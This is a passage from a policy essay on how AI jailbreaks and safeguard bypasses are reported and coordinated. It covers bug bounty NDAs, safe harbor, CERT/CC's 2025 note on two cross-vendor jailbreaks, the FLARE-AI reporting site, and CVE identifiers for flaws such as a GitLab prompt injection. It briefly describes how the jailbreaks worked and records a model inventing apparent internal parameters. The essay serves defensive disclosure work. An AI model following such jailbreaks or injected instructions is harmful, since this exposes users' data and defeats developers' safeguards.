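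There are decent reasons for some secrecy. Nobody should publish a method for getting weapons advice while it still works, and a company that invites strangers to look for one will want more than a verbal promise. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 round also got early access to unreleased safeguards. These reasons justify protecting the prompts, the dangerous answers and the unreleased safeguards, but they don't explain why a finder should still have to conceal that a universal jailbreak existed a year after it was fixed. The argument from early access is weaker still for OpenAI's bounty, which tests models that customers already use.

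Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They could also notify governments and other affected developers.

Anthropic's program for Fable 5 already goes further. Anthropic announced it on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others, after restoring access to the model. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing an NDA, may publish after coordinating the timing, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber than about CBRN, since the US government had just forced the issue. They may be right, but the risks also differ. Defenders can patch much of the software that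 a cyber jailbreak would help attack, while information about making a pathogen stays useful to an attacker for a long time. This would justify stricter control of details in biology, but not permanent silence about results.

The terms may also put off people whose help the companies want. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organization what is wrong with it. Commenters on the forum Hacker News were mostly critical of the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one who was interested in the work wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence, and nobody has counted the qualified people who stayed away. But someone who refuses the NDA and gets no answer by email can keep the finding private or post it on X, neither of which does much for public safety.

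### The British advice, and the cost of reading reports

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute took a cautiously favorable view of jailbreak programs in September 2025. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the work as adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two bodies drew on the institute's evaluations of leading models' safeguards and its experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents, run with the company Gray Swan. They considered both bounty programs, which pay finders, and disclosure programs, where payment is optional.

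Their first recommendation is that a developer have a mature process for managing security and disclosure before launch, or it may mishandle the bypasses that people send in. It should also look for weaknesses itself and deal with what it finds, so that it doesn't pay outsiders for flaws it could easily have found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the program then needs a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, with a unique ID for each and tools for copying and sharing the conversation.

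The two bodies warned that sorting and managing reports could cost a lot, and that having a program doesn't by itself make a model safer. Ordinary software companies have since run into the first problem. In July 2026 GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic's rules let it close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical, and require finders to validate each problem and supply a working demonstration.

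The work of triage also helps explain why jailbreak bounties are private. Anthropic said it made its 2025 round invite-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. Limiting paid testing this way is reasonable, since each participant may submit many attempts, but a developer can pay a vetted group and still accept unpaid reports from anyone. The form for those reports could ask for the harm area, the number of attempts and the success rate, so that staff could read the apparent universal jailbreaks first.

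The NCSC and the institute left several questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where a customer will deploy the model, and how public these programs should be.

European standards now go slightly beyond voluntary good practice. *The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by Booth and Woolslayer, describes the voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025 and expected to inform the work of ETSI, a European standards body. The resulting standard, ETSI EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It requires developers and system operators (the organizations that deploy an AI system) to publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy.

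A company that adopts the standard must offer a reporting channel, which 96 of the companies in the Edinburgh study did not. But the standard requires a policy on vulnerabilities, so a company that doesn't regard jailbreaks as vulnerabilities could probably still exclude them, as Google does, if its policy is clear and accessible. The standard applies only to companies that adopt it, or whose customers or regulators insist on it.

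### Safe harbor

A finder who does everything properly may still worry about the consequences, because testing a safeguard means asking a model for things that the developer's terms forbid, often many times and from one account. This may look exactly like an attack to the company's monitoring systems. Safe harbor is a promise not to sue, ban or report researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause of some kind in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

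Many of these promises are narrower than the full definition. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its policy if the researcher made a good-faith effort, which Anthropic alone decides. The clause doesn't mention suspending accounts, so an evaluator who faces no legal problem may still lose an account during a test and be unable to finish the work or check the repair.

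The promise also doesn't clearly protect people who report jailbreaks. It covers research "in accordance with this Policy", and the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope while inviting people to report them by email. Anthropic may well intend to protect people who accept that invitation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see this as a general problem, because developers' usage policies prohibit seeking harmful outputs and their security programs often exclude jailbreaks. Even when Anthropic approves security researchers and relaxes some cyber safeguards for them, its usage policy still applies to them in full.

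Publication deadlines can also conflict with a developer's policy. Anthropic states that it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to reveal nothing to the public or a third party until it confirms in writing. Its policy sets no time limit for that confirmation and requires reports to be unconditional. An evaluator who follows Transluce's policy and announces publication in 60 days, whatever the company says, could lose the protection by keeping to the deadline. A developer could fix this by adding one sentence that promises confirmation within a stated period unless both sides agree to extend it.

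A researcher can also lose this protection because of sanctions. Anthropic will generally presume that researchers are acting in good faith if they meet a list of conditions, one of which is that they don't appear on any sanctions list or live in a country that the US government has sanctioned. The policy doesn't specify whether this means only countries under a broad embargo or also those where the United States has sanctioned particular people and companies. The second reading would exclude researchers in many countries, including some with strong AI laboratories.

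A company's safe harbor binds only that company, not another company that hosts the model, a customer whose product the evaluator tested, or a prosecutor. National hacking laws also differ in what they allow.

### Evaluators with a contract

Some evaluators bypass the public channels because the developer has invited them to test its systems. They know whom to contact and may see systems that no outsider can reach. The developer still may not act on their findings. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies listen to findings from evaluators in this position but still dispute their severity and decide alone when to update safeguards.

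What contracted evaluators may publish depends on their agreements with developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI both announced unusually favorable terms in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October), Anthropic said it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't block publication. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November) describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

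Oddly, an embedded evaluator, who may learn a company's most sensitive secrets, can publish a critical report with some passages removed, while a member of the public who finds a universal jailbreak through a bounty program may be unable to publish anything, despite having seen far less. An outsider who signs nothing isn't bound by an NDA, but may have no protection from the company and no one there who will read the report.

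The embedded terms suggest that developers can protect confidential details without controlling a whole report. They would be easy to adapt for bounties, so that the company could remove dangerous prompts and ask for more time but could not veto publication. How well the terms work, especially in a dispute, depends on details such as who decides whether a redaction is narrow and whether an evaluator can refuse a delay. An evaluator that wants its access renewed also has a reason not to contest a redaction or delay.

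## Coordinating one flaw across many developers

A bounty program or a security inbox connects a finder with one developer, but many jailbreaks also work on other developers' models. Suppose a finder tells one company about a jailbreak that works on five companies' models. The company blocks it within a week, and the finder publishes it, as the two had agreed. People can use the jailbreak on the other four companies' models, though those companies were not told about it.

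The first company could warn the other four, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The finder could write to all five instead, but each company has its own form and its own rules about what it accepts. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. The finder would then have to negotiate a publication date with each company, and might already have signed a bounty agreement that leaves it unclear whether telling the others is allowed. A coordinator can handle the reporting and negotiation instead.

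### The coordinator's job

The CERT Coordination Center describes disclosure as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and "who else should I tell?" until there is nobody left to tell. This is usually quick with one vendor, but with many it is complicated enough that Householder (2022) wrote a formal protocol for it in *Designing Vultron*.

The coordinator first needs a secure way to receive the report and enough detail to act on it, including the model, its version and how the finder accessed it. The coordinator also needs to know whether the flaw is already public, because if it is, there is little left to embargo.

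Next, the coordinator checks the report by rerunning the method, ideally enough times to estimate a success rate, and judging whether the answers are dangerous. Skipping this step wastes a lot of work when there are many recipients, because every developer has to investigate the same mistake.

Finding out who is affected is harder. A coordinator can try a jailbreak on the best-known chatbots, but doing so may break the companies' usage rules, and one company's safe harbor doesn't cover tests on another company's model. Many other companies build these models into their own products. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) pointed out that no listing showed which products used which algorithms, so there was no easy way to notify particular vendors. Language models have the same problem. Stanford CRFM notes that companies often put them into prominent products without the public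 knowing in advance. A coordinator could ask each developer to warn its business customers, since the developer knows who they are.

The coordinator then notifies the affected developers, preferably all at once. If one hears weeks before the rest, its fix or a careless remark from its staff may reveal the method while the others are still unprepared. But each extra recipient could leak the report. If 12 organizations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance that at least one will is about 11%. It therefore makes sense to send the full method only to organizations that can do something about the flaw.

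All the developers need to work to the same publication date. The slowest developer can delay the others unless the coordinator is willing to publish without that developer's agreement, as CERT/CC has been since 2000. Finally, the coordinator publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and what users can do about it, lists the affected products and credits the finder.

### Two jailbreaks and eight services

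In spring 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) coordinated the disclosure of two jailbreaks that affected several companies' AI services. It published vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, on April 25. David Kuzsmar had reported a jailbreak that used a fictional scenario, and Jacob Liddle one that began by asking the model how it should not reply. Each worked across the services with nearly identical wording, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness.

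Kuzsmar's jailbreak affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Liddle's jailbreak affected all of them except Meta AI. The note lists seven companies that CERT/CC notified.

| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement printed in the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
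| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes, dated March 27 |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | April 8 | 17 | None |

Five of the seven heard on the same day, but X had about a third as much time. Microsoft isn't on the list, although the note names its Copilot as affected. CERT/CC may have reached Microsoft some other way.

DeepSeek thanked CERT/CC but disagreed about the finding, which it considered a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. The example it received apparently included what looked like the model's internal parameters and its system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every conversation. DeepSeek said that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It promised to keep improving the model's protections.

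The note lists DeepSeek among the services affected by the first jailbreak, but also records its status as "Not Affected". That label makes sense for ordinary software, where a vendor either ships the faulty code or doesn't. Here it seems to mean only that DeepSeek rejected the word "vulnerability", since the company accepted in its statement that the jailbreak happened. A reader who checked only the label would wrongly conclude that the jailbreak didn't work on DeepSeek.

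The one-sentence section on solutions says that various affected vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. It doesn't name the vendors, and the only statement in the note, DeepSeek's, mentions no specific change. The note also recommends no action for users. This is understandable for someone who chats with a closed model, since the developer makes the repair. But a company that had built a product on one of these services would have wanted to know whether its supplier had acted, and anyone running their own copy of a DeepSeek model needed separate advice.

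CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services. It tracked them under its own numbers, and the note included no CVE identifiers. The result was reasonable for two low-severity findings. Seven companies received a warning, the finders got public credit, and anyone can see which companies had given CERT/CC a statement by publication. If Kuzsmar and Liddle had emailed the companies themselves and heard nothing, there would have been no such record. The same result would be worrying for a universal jailbreak that helped with weapons, because outsiders still couldn't tell which models were safe.

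### What CERT/CC's staff learned from AI cases

Carnegie Mellon had been preparing for such cases since 2023, when its Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team. At a security conference, two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described the team's first six months, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). They concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, that these occur throughout an AI system, and that established security processes are a good basis for handling them. They also found that the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder and the tools for finding vulnerabilities weren't good enough yet. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

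The first conclusion holds better for some flaws than others. The team's definition of a vulnerability covers ordinary software bugs, weaknesses in machine learning that an attacker can exploit, and flaws that allow combined attacks on AI and computer systems. A security team knows what to do if the software that runs a model on graphics chips leaks memory. A jailbreak fits less well, and DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC shows that a developer may not accept one as a vulnerability.

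*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* had earlier argued that coordination depends on shared knowledge, which security staff and researchers who study attacks on machine learning largely lacked. Its example was CERT/CC's note on the weakness in image classifiers. If CERT/CC had given that weakness a CVE identifier, the researchers who discovered it would probably have been confused, because they had known about it for years. The identifier might still have helped get the two groups talking.

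The gap also exists inside AI companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers often provide no clear way to report a jailbreak to the right team, and that the two have had to contact people on those teams personally. A coordinator needs its own contacts among the people who maintain each model's safeguards, because an advisory sent only to the security inbox may go to someone whose job is to protect the company's servers.

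### A standard report and a center to route it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by 34 authors from AI, law, security and policy, made three proposals for fixing this. Stanford CRFM summarizes them.

The first is a standard flaw report for evaluators, with a checklist for responsible research. The report identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. A shared format would make it easier to notice when two finders have reported the same flaw in different models.

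Under the second proposal, developers would offer safe harbor to researchers who follow the rules, run bounties for flaws as well as security bugs, and replace the bare email address with a reporting system. The system would let finders stay anonymous and still talk to the company while it reproduced and fixed the problem.

The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to everyone with a part in the fix, which could include the training data supplier, the developer, hosts, app makers and government agencies. The public would hear about the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and help settle requests to extend it.

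The proposals depend on one another. A center that receives a different kind of report from every finder will spend its time on follow-up questions, and finders won't send reports if they expect a lawsuit. Since then, some of the same researchers have built a working version of the first proposal and part of the third.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is a free, open-source website where anyone can write a report about a general-purpose AI system and choose who should receive it. Its makers began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies and AI incident databases, and released the website on July 1, 2026.

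Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 forms let people report anonymously, and 9 had a route to public disclosure. The shortest form, for OpenAI's bug bounty, had 7 fields, and the longest, from the nonprofit MITRE, had 53. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients called this information critical for deciding what to handle first.

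Eight of the 12 systems count as coordinating with other organizations because their operators have a process for sharing reports with others, such as governments or affected vendors. These eight include the bug programs of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Operators that have such a process may still seldom use it to warn a rival.

Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and four came from CERT/CC, MITRE and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. Some researchers warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested detecting duplicates by meaning instead of exact wording.

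The consultation focused on North American and European organizations, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, and this gap matters for transferable flaws. The list of those consulted includes four of the seven companies that CERT/CC notified in 2025 (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), but not DeepSeek, Mistral AI or X.

Writing a report takes eight steps. The form first asks three yes-or-no questions:

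- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the ordinary submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types and determine which questions come next. A finder whose chatbot gave bad medical advice, for instance, doesn't have to answer questions about an attacker's methods.

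The finder then identifies the system, describes what happened and rates its severity separately for individuals and for society. The separate ratings are useful for a flaw like flattery, which may do little harm to one user but a lot across millions. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough finder can fill in up to 30. Finally, the finder downloads the report and chooses recipients from a list, where the site preselects the developers, coordinators and databases that seem relevant.

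FLARE-AI reports are machine-readable, so software can convert them into the formats that other organizations use. One of these organizations is CERT/CC, which handles cases on a platform called VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the AI response team review each FLARE-AI report that reaches VINCE and, if the report warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. McIlvenny, who advised the project, said that someone who spots a problem in one model isn't checking whether other vendors share it. CERT/CC can check this, then issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes.

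FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC matters more than its list of recipients, because a finder who sends one report to ten companies then has ten separate conversations, possibly with ten different publication dates. FLARE-AI handles the forms but doesn't check whether the report is true, and it leaves the coordination to CERT/CC.

When the site launched, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For other recipients, it gave the finder a list of addressees and a file to send. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage with it. Its effect on how many flaws people report, or how fast companies fix them, is unknown, and Longpre and colleagues leave this to future research.

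### Who should coordinate

CERT/CC is one candidate for permanent coordinator. Another is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has brokered an agreement for its members to share information about jailbreaks and how to block them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse, which doesn't exist yet.

Their clearinghouse would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had verified. It would grade every report against one standard, written with input from all the leading developers, and then notify the affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share fixes, for example by hosting data for training their filters. After the embargo, finders could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the participating developers.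 The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occurred, how severe they were and how long each model took to repair.

Finders and developers want different things from a coordinator. A finder needs to know that a company can't suppress the report, and CERT/CC has the best record on this because it has published on a deadline for decades. The clearinghouse promises to do the same. There is less reason to trust the Forum to publish, because a jailbreak that works on every member's model embarrasses all of them. Outsiders also can't see how much the Forum's members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for that information to be made public.

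Developers may be more open with companies that have signed the same agreement than with a government-funded team. According to Householder's report on the coordination protocol, the US Department of Homeland Security paid for the work and the Department of Defense sponsors the institute. A Chinese company might hesitate to discuss a weak safeguard with such a body, and choosing a coordinator gets harder when governments distrust each other. DeepSeek did answer CERT/CC about a low-severity jailbreak, and its reply is the only one in the note. A company may be less forthcoming when the subject is a chemical weapon.

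The clearinghouse's weak point is that its funding could bias its grades. If developers pay the bounties, a low grade saves them money and embarrassment, and a coordinator that depends on their continued participation has a reason to grade leniently. Fixed annual contributions, set before anyone knows how many flaws will be found, would reduce this problem. The published figures would also help, since outsiders could notice if almost no flaws received a high grade.

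CERT/CC's public funding avoids that conflict, but its staff are limited and it already turns away some valid reports. Participants at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July said that AI was increasing the number of vulnerability reports and the work of triaging and validating them. CERT/CC's staff would have to divide their attention between these reports and jailbreaks. If governments want CERT/CC to handle large numbers of AI flaws, they will have to pay for more staff.

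None of the three could safely judge every dangerous answer with security staff alone. Carnegie Mellon's AI team focuses on AI used by defense and national security organizations. Its members work mainly in security, networks and machine learning, and they can bring in outside specialists when needed. The Forum has worked on how to report biological findings, and developers have their own specialists, although those specialists would be judging their employers' products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse work with outside specialists. This seems right, and CERT/CC could do the same. A few vetted biologists and chemists could assess the answers while the coordinator dealt with the companies.

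CERT/CC can write to any company in the world but can't make it reply or fix anything, and its links with AI developers are still developing. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The Forum's agreement covers only its members, so a finder whose jailbreak also works on a nonmember's model would need another way to reach that company. The clearinghouse could notify everyone, but companies that hadn't joined wouldn't have committed to its embargo or its grades.

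The clearinghouse's identity checks would also exclude some finders, because a researcher who fears prosecution at home may be willing to report only anonymously, which CERT/CC allows. The checks still make sense for people who handle weapons-related material, and they would help stop criminals from using the clearinghouse to learn what others had found.

For now, CERT/CC is the most practical choice because it already exists, accepts reports about any company's system and has handled a case of this kind. The Forum's agreement is better suited to sharing fixes after a report has arrived. A clearinghouse would be worth building if developers committed to it beforehand, particularly to a shared deadline and to letting finders publish, but without those commitments it would only give finders another place to send reports.

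### Keeping many unfixed flaws in one place

Any successful coordinator would build up a collection of working attacks on the most capable models. Someone who broke in could steal methods that took dozens of people months to find. Longpre and colleagues recognize this danger and designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally. They also describe access controls that would give developers full technical details and incident databases only the public information.

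A coordinator that manages an embargo can't go that far, because it must keep records of what it has received and whom it has told. CERT/CC therefore carries some of this risk already. The clearinghouse would carry more if it hosted shared data for training filters, because a useful collection would need many examples of successful jailbreaks. The Forum's approach might avoid a single large store, but sharing attacks among member companies leaves copies in several places, and their security depends on the least careful company.

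The coordinator can limit the damage by keeping less information. For most of its work it needs only a general description of the flaw, the list of affected models, the dates and the success rates. The finder could send the exact prompts, encrypted, directly to each developer, and the coordinator would hold a copy only while it checks the report. Once a specialist has judged the dangerous answers, the coordinator seldom needs to keep them. Keeping less makes it harder to recheck an old flaw, though the developers would still have the prompts.

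Deleting attack prompts after a repair works well for closed models. But open-weight models may never be completely repaired, because old copies stay in use, so a coordinator that kept every unfixed attack would accumulate more and more of them.

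## Giving a flaw an identifier and a severity score

A coordinator with many unfixed attacks on file needs a way to refer to each one and decide which is most urgent. For ordinary software, it would use a CVE identifier and a severity score, but CERT/CC gave the two jailbreaks it handled in 2025 only its own tracking numbers and the words "low severity". Whether a jailbreak can have a CVE identifier depends on an argument that CERT/CC staff began five years earlier.

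### The 2020 thought experiment

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Its test case was the weakness in classifiers trained by gradient descent, which CERT/CC had published without a CVE identifier. The four authors, all from Carnegie Mellon, checked the weakness against each clause of the CVE rules of the time. It arguably violated a security policy, because an attacker could push a classifier's error rate above what its owner accepted. The rules also required a single identifier when there was no secure way to use a specification, and nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. A literal reading of the rules therefore called for one identifier covering every affected product.

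Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts still thought the flaw shouldn't have a CVE identifier, because nobody owned gradient descent and some trained models never receive input from an attacker. Many organizations also had to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, and the only remedy here was to build other defenses around the model. Those who objected preferred to record the weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog of types of mistake. "Buffer overflow" is a CWE entry, and any number of CVE records can be examples of it.

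The authors also considered giving identifiers to trained models, which have versions and can stay in use for years. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that stopped two popular image-recognition models from detecting the person wearing it. An advisory about those models could recommend a specific measure such as infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt. But at the time, an attacker could defeat any trained model whose defenses they knew, so every release would have carried an open identifier. Researchers might have stopped sharing their models to avoid the stigma.

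The paper made no recommendation but mentioned a possible precedent from 2019, when a flaw in Apple's Face ID received a CVE identifier and Apple fixed it by improving the machine learning models.

### What the rules allow now

The CVE Program's current rules, approved in August 2026, include a broader definition of a vulnerability alongside the familiar one about confidentiality, integrity and availability. The broader definition covers any behavior that lets someone violate a stated or implied security policy. If a developer's ban on helping with malware counts as a security policy, a jailbreak that produces malware would qualify as a vulnerability.

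Under the rules for assigning identifiers, numbering authorities should not treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. Refusal training and filters fit that description well, because nobody expects them to catch everything. There are exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific implementation mistakes. A coding error that made a filter skip attached files could therefore get a number, but a story that persuades the model to answer a request it should refuse usually could not. A universal jailbreak that nearly always worked would be a hard case, since one could argue that the safeguard was fundamentally ineffective. If an authority can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number so that people can discuss the problem.

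The developer often decides first whether a flaw gets an identifier. OpenAI (2025), a numbering authority for its own products, excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy. It also generally assigns numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to problems on its servers, which would rule out most flaws in ChatGPT even if jailbreaks counted. According to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, Anthropic became a numbering authority for its own software and services in July 2026.

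A finder can challenge a developer's refusal to assign an identifier, but the route depends on whether the flaw is public. If it is, the question goes to a higher-level Root, which can overrule the developer. If the flaw is still private and the developer decides it isn't a vulnerability, the finder must use the program's dispute procedure. This gives finders a slight incentive to publish early, which coordinated disclosure is meant to discourage.

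The CVE Program has been working on clearer guidance since August 2024, when it formed an AI working group. In January 2025 the group was still clarifying the program's position, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October it had drafted a playbook for organizations that release AI products, and it told the Board that most problems arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves. In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller reports an early conclusion by the group about prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text that an AI system reads. An injection that only gets past detection generally shouldn't receive a CVE identifier, but one that exposes personal data can.

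### A flaw that received a number

GitLab sells software for storing code and tracking programmers' work. A flaw in one of its products let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task list. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2024-3303. Its record, reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists the affected versions, starting at 16.0, and the three releases that fixed it (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2). A customer could check its installed version against the list and upgrade.

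David Kuzsmar's jailbreak of eight AI services had no such list of versions, and CERT/CC had no upgrade to recommend. The jailbreak gave the person typing the prompt answers that the developers wanted to withhold, but it didn't break any boundary between one user and another.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this distinction by comparing a model to a database. If a website passes a stranger's text straight to its database, an attacker may be able to read private records, even though the database is working as designed. The fault is in the website, so any CVE identifier belongs there too. NVIDIA would ask whether an identifier helps users find and repair a problem in one particular model, or only records that all models are open to a known kind of attack. It makes an exception for models that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because the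 poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track.

This is a good argument against assigning an identifier to the general fact that people can jailbreak models. It is less convincing for a specific universal jailbreak, which may work on some models and not others, and which a developer can block. Unlike NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favors building new standards for AI vulnerabilities into the CVE Program.

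Drawing the line at the application also has the odd result that a jailbreak of eight major services has no CVE identifier, while a system prompt leak in one product does. By mid-November 2026, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, listed 29 CVE records under the same weakness type as GitLab's flaw. One of them covers a product whose chat assistant could be prompted to reveal its system prompt. Anthropic, a leading developer, publishes its own models' system prompts and doesn't regard their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk.

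### Counting flaws, versions and fixes

Even if the CVE Program accepted jailbreaks, someone would have to decide how many separate flaws they represent. Under the program's rules, flaws count separately if someone can fix them independently, and should share a single number when this is unclear. For a jailbreak, the count depends on the repair. If the developer blocks one exact phrase, every rewording needs its own repair and looks like a new flaw, whereas training a filter on the general method makes a hundred rewordings one flaw. It is sensible to give the method one number and split it later if a repair stops only some variants, which the rules allow.

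Counting flaws across companies is harder still. In 2025, CERT/CC used one number for Kuzsmar's jailbreak method, which affected eight services, and another for Jacob Liddle's, which affected seven. Under the CVE rules, products that don't share faulty code should have separate numbers, so the two methods could have needed up to 15, or fewer if some of the services ran the same model. But if nobody knows how to build a language model that resists a method, one could apply the rule about insecure specifications, as the 2020 paper did for gradient descent, and use one number per method. This is much more useful for a coordinator because it keeps all the companies' responses in one place.

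The record also has to identify what is affected. GitLab's customers can see which version they run, but the developer of a hosted model can change a filter without changing the model's name. The CVE rules let a record use dates instead of version numbers. If an evaluator gets a jailbreak to work on March 3 and finds on March 20 that it fails, the record could give both dates and the service and settings tested, without specifying when the change happened. It shouldn't claim that the model is safe everywhere, since another host may run the same model without the new filter.

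"Fixed" needs similar care. Under the rules, an authority can assign a number before a flaw is fixed, but it is difficult to record when the flaw has gone. If a bypass fails n times in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is about 3/n. After 300 failures, the rate is probably below 1%. But at 1%, someone who kept trying would still have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts, unless the developer noticed and closed the account. A useful record would replace "fixed" with the test result, such as "no successes in 300 attempts on March 20".

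When a repair fixes only part of a flaw, the rules already let the authority keep the old identifier or assign a new one. For jailbreaks, keeping the old identifier is better because a customer can then see, for example, that the developer has repaired the same method three times.

### What a number would be good for

In July 2026 Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told a CVE Program forum that the program exists to solve a naming problem. An identifier is useful even when a flaw has no patch. Keller points out that without identifiers, findings about AI are scattered across blogs, code repositories and separate advisories, so security teams struggle to spot duplicates or compare severity. A bank that builds a customer service assistant on someone else's model could use the identifier to ask its supplier whether a jailbreak still works, and an evaluator could use it to check whether a finding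 is new.

A CVE identifier can create obligations that a plain name doesn't. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* explains that when US rules required civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually took "known" to mean those with CVE identifiers. Scanning tools also rely on these identifiers. If a chatbot jailbreak had one, an agency using that chatbot might have to fix something that only the developer could change, or stop using the chatbot over a minor flaw.

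Other catalogs avoid this problem, but they serve different purposes. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development and assigns its own identifiers to entries. It covers ethical and performance problems as well as security, so it could include a finding about flattery that doesn't belong in the CVE list. MITRE ATLAS classifies what attackers do. In February 2026, it had 84 techniques grouped under 16 broader tactics, according to Last Week in AI. Jailbreaking a language model is a single technique, so an ATLAS label can identify a report as a jailbreak but can't distinguish it from other jailbreaks.

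*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposed another database, to go with an "AI bill of materials" that documents each model in a standard format. If companies published these documents for their products, a coordinator could look up which products contain an affected model.

None of these catalogs has the CVE list's reach, and neither an AVID entry nor an ATLAS label obliges a developer to respond. For now, the most practical arrangement is to give CVE identifiers to flaws in the surrounding software, and to give specific jailbreaks that matter to several companies both a CERT/CC number and an ATLAS label for the type of attack. CERT/CC already issues numbers for problems outside the CVE Program's scope.

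### Where CVSS fits badly

CVSS is the common severity score that vendors and coordinators use first. In version 3.1, its base score combines two groups of measures. One group describes how easy the attack is, based on whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. The other describes the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and whether that damage spreads beyond the faulty component.

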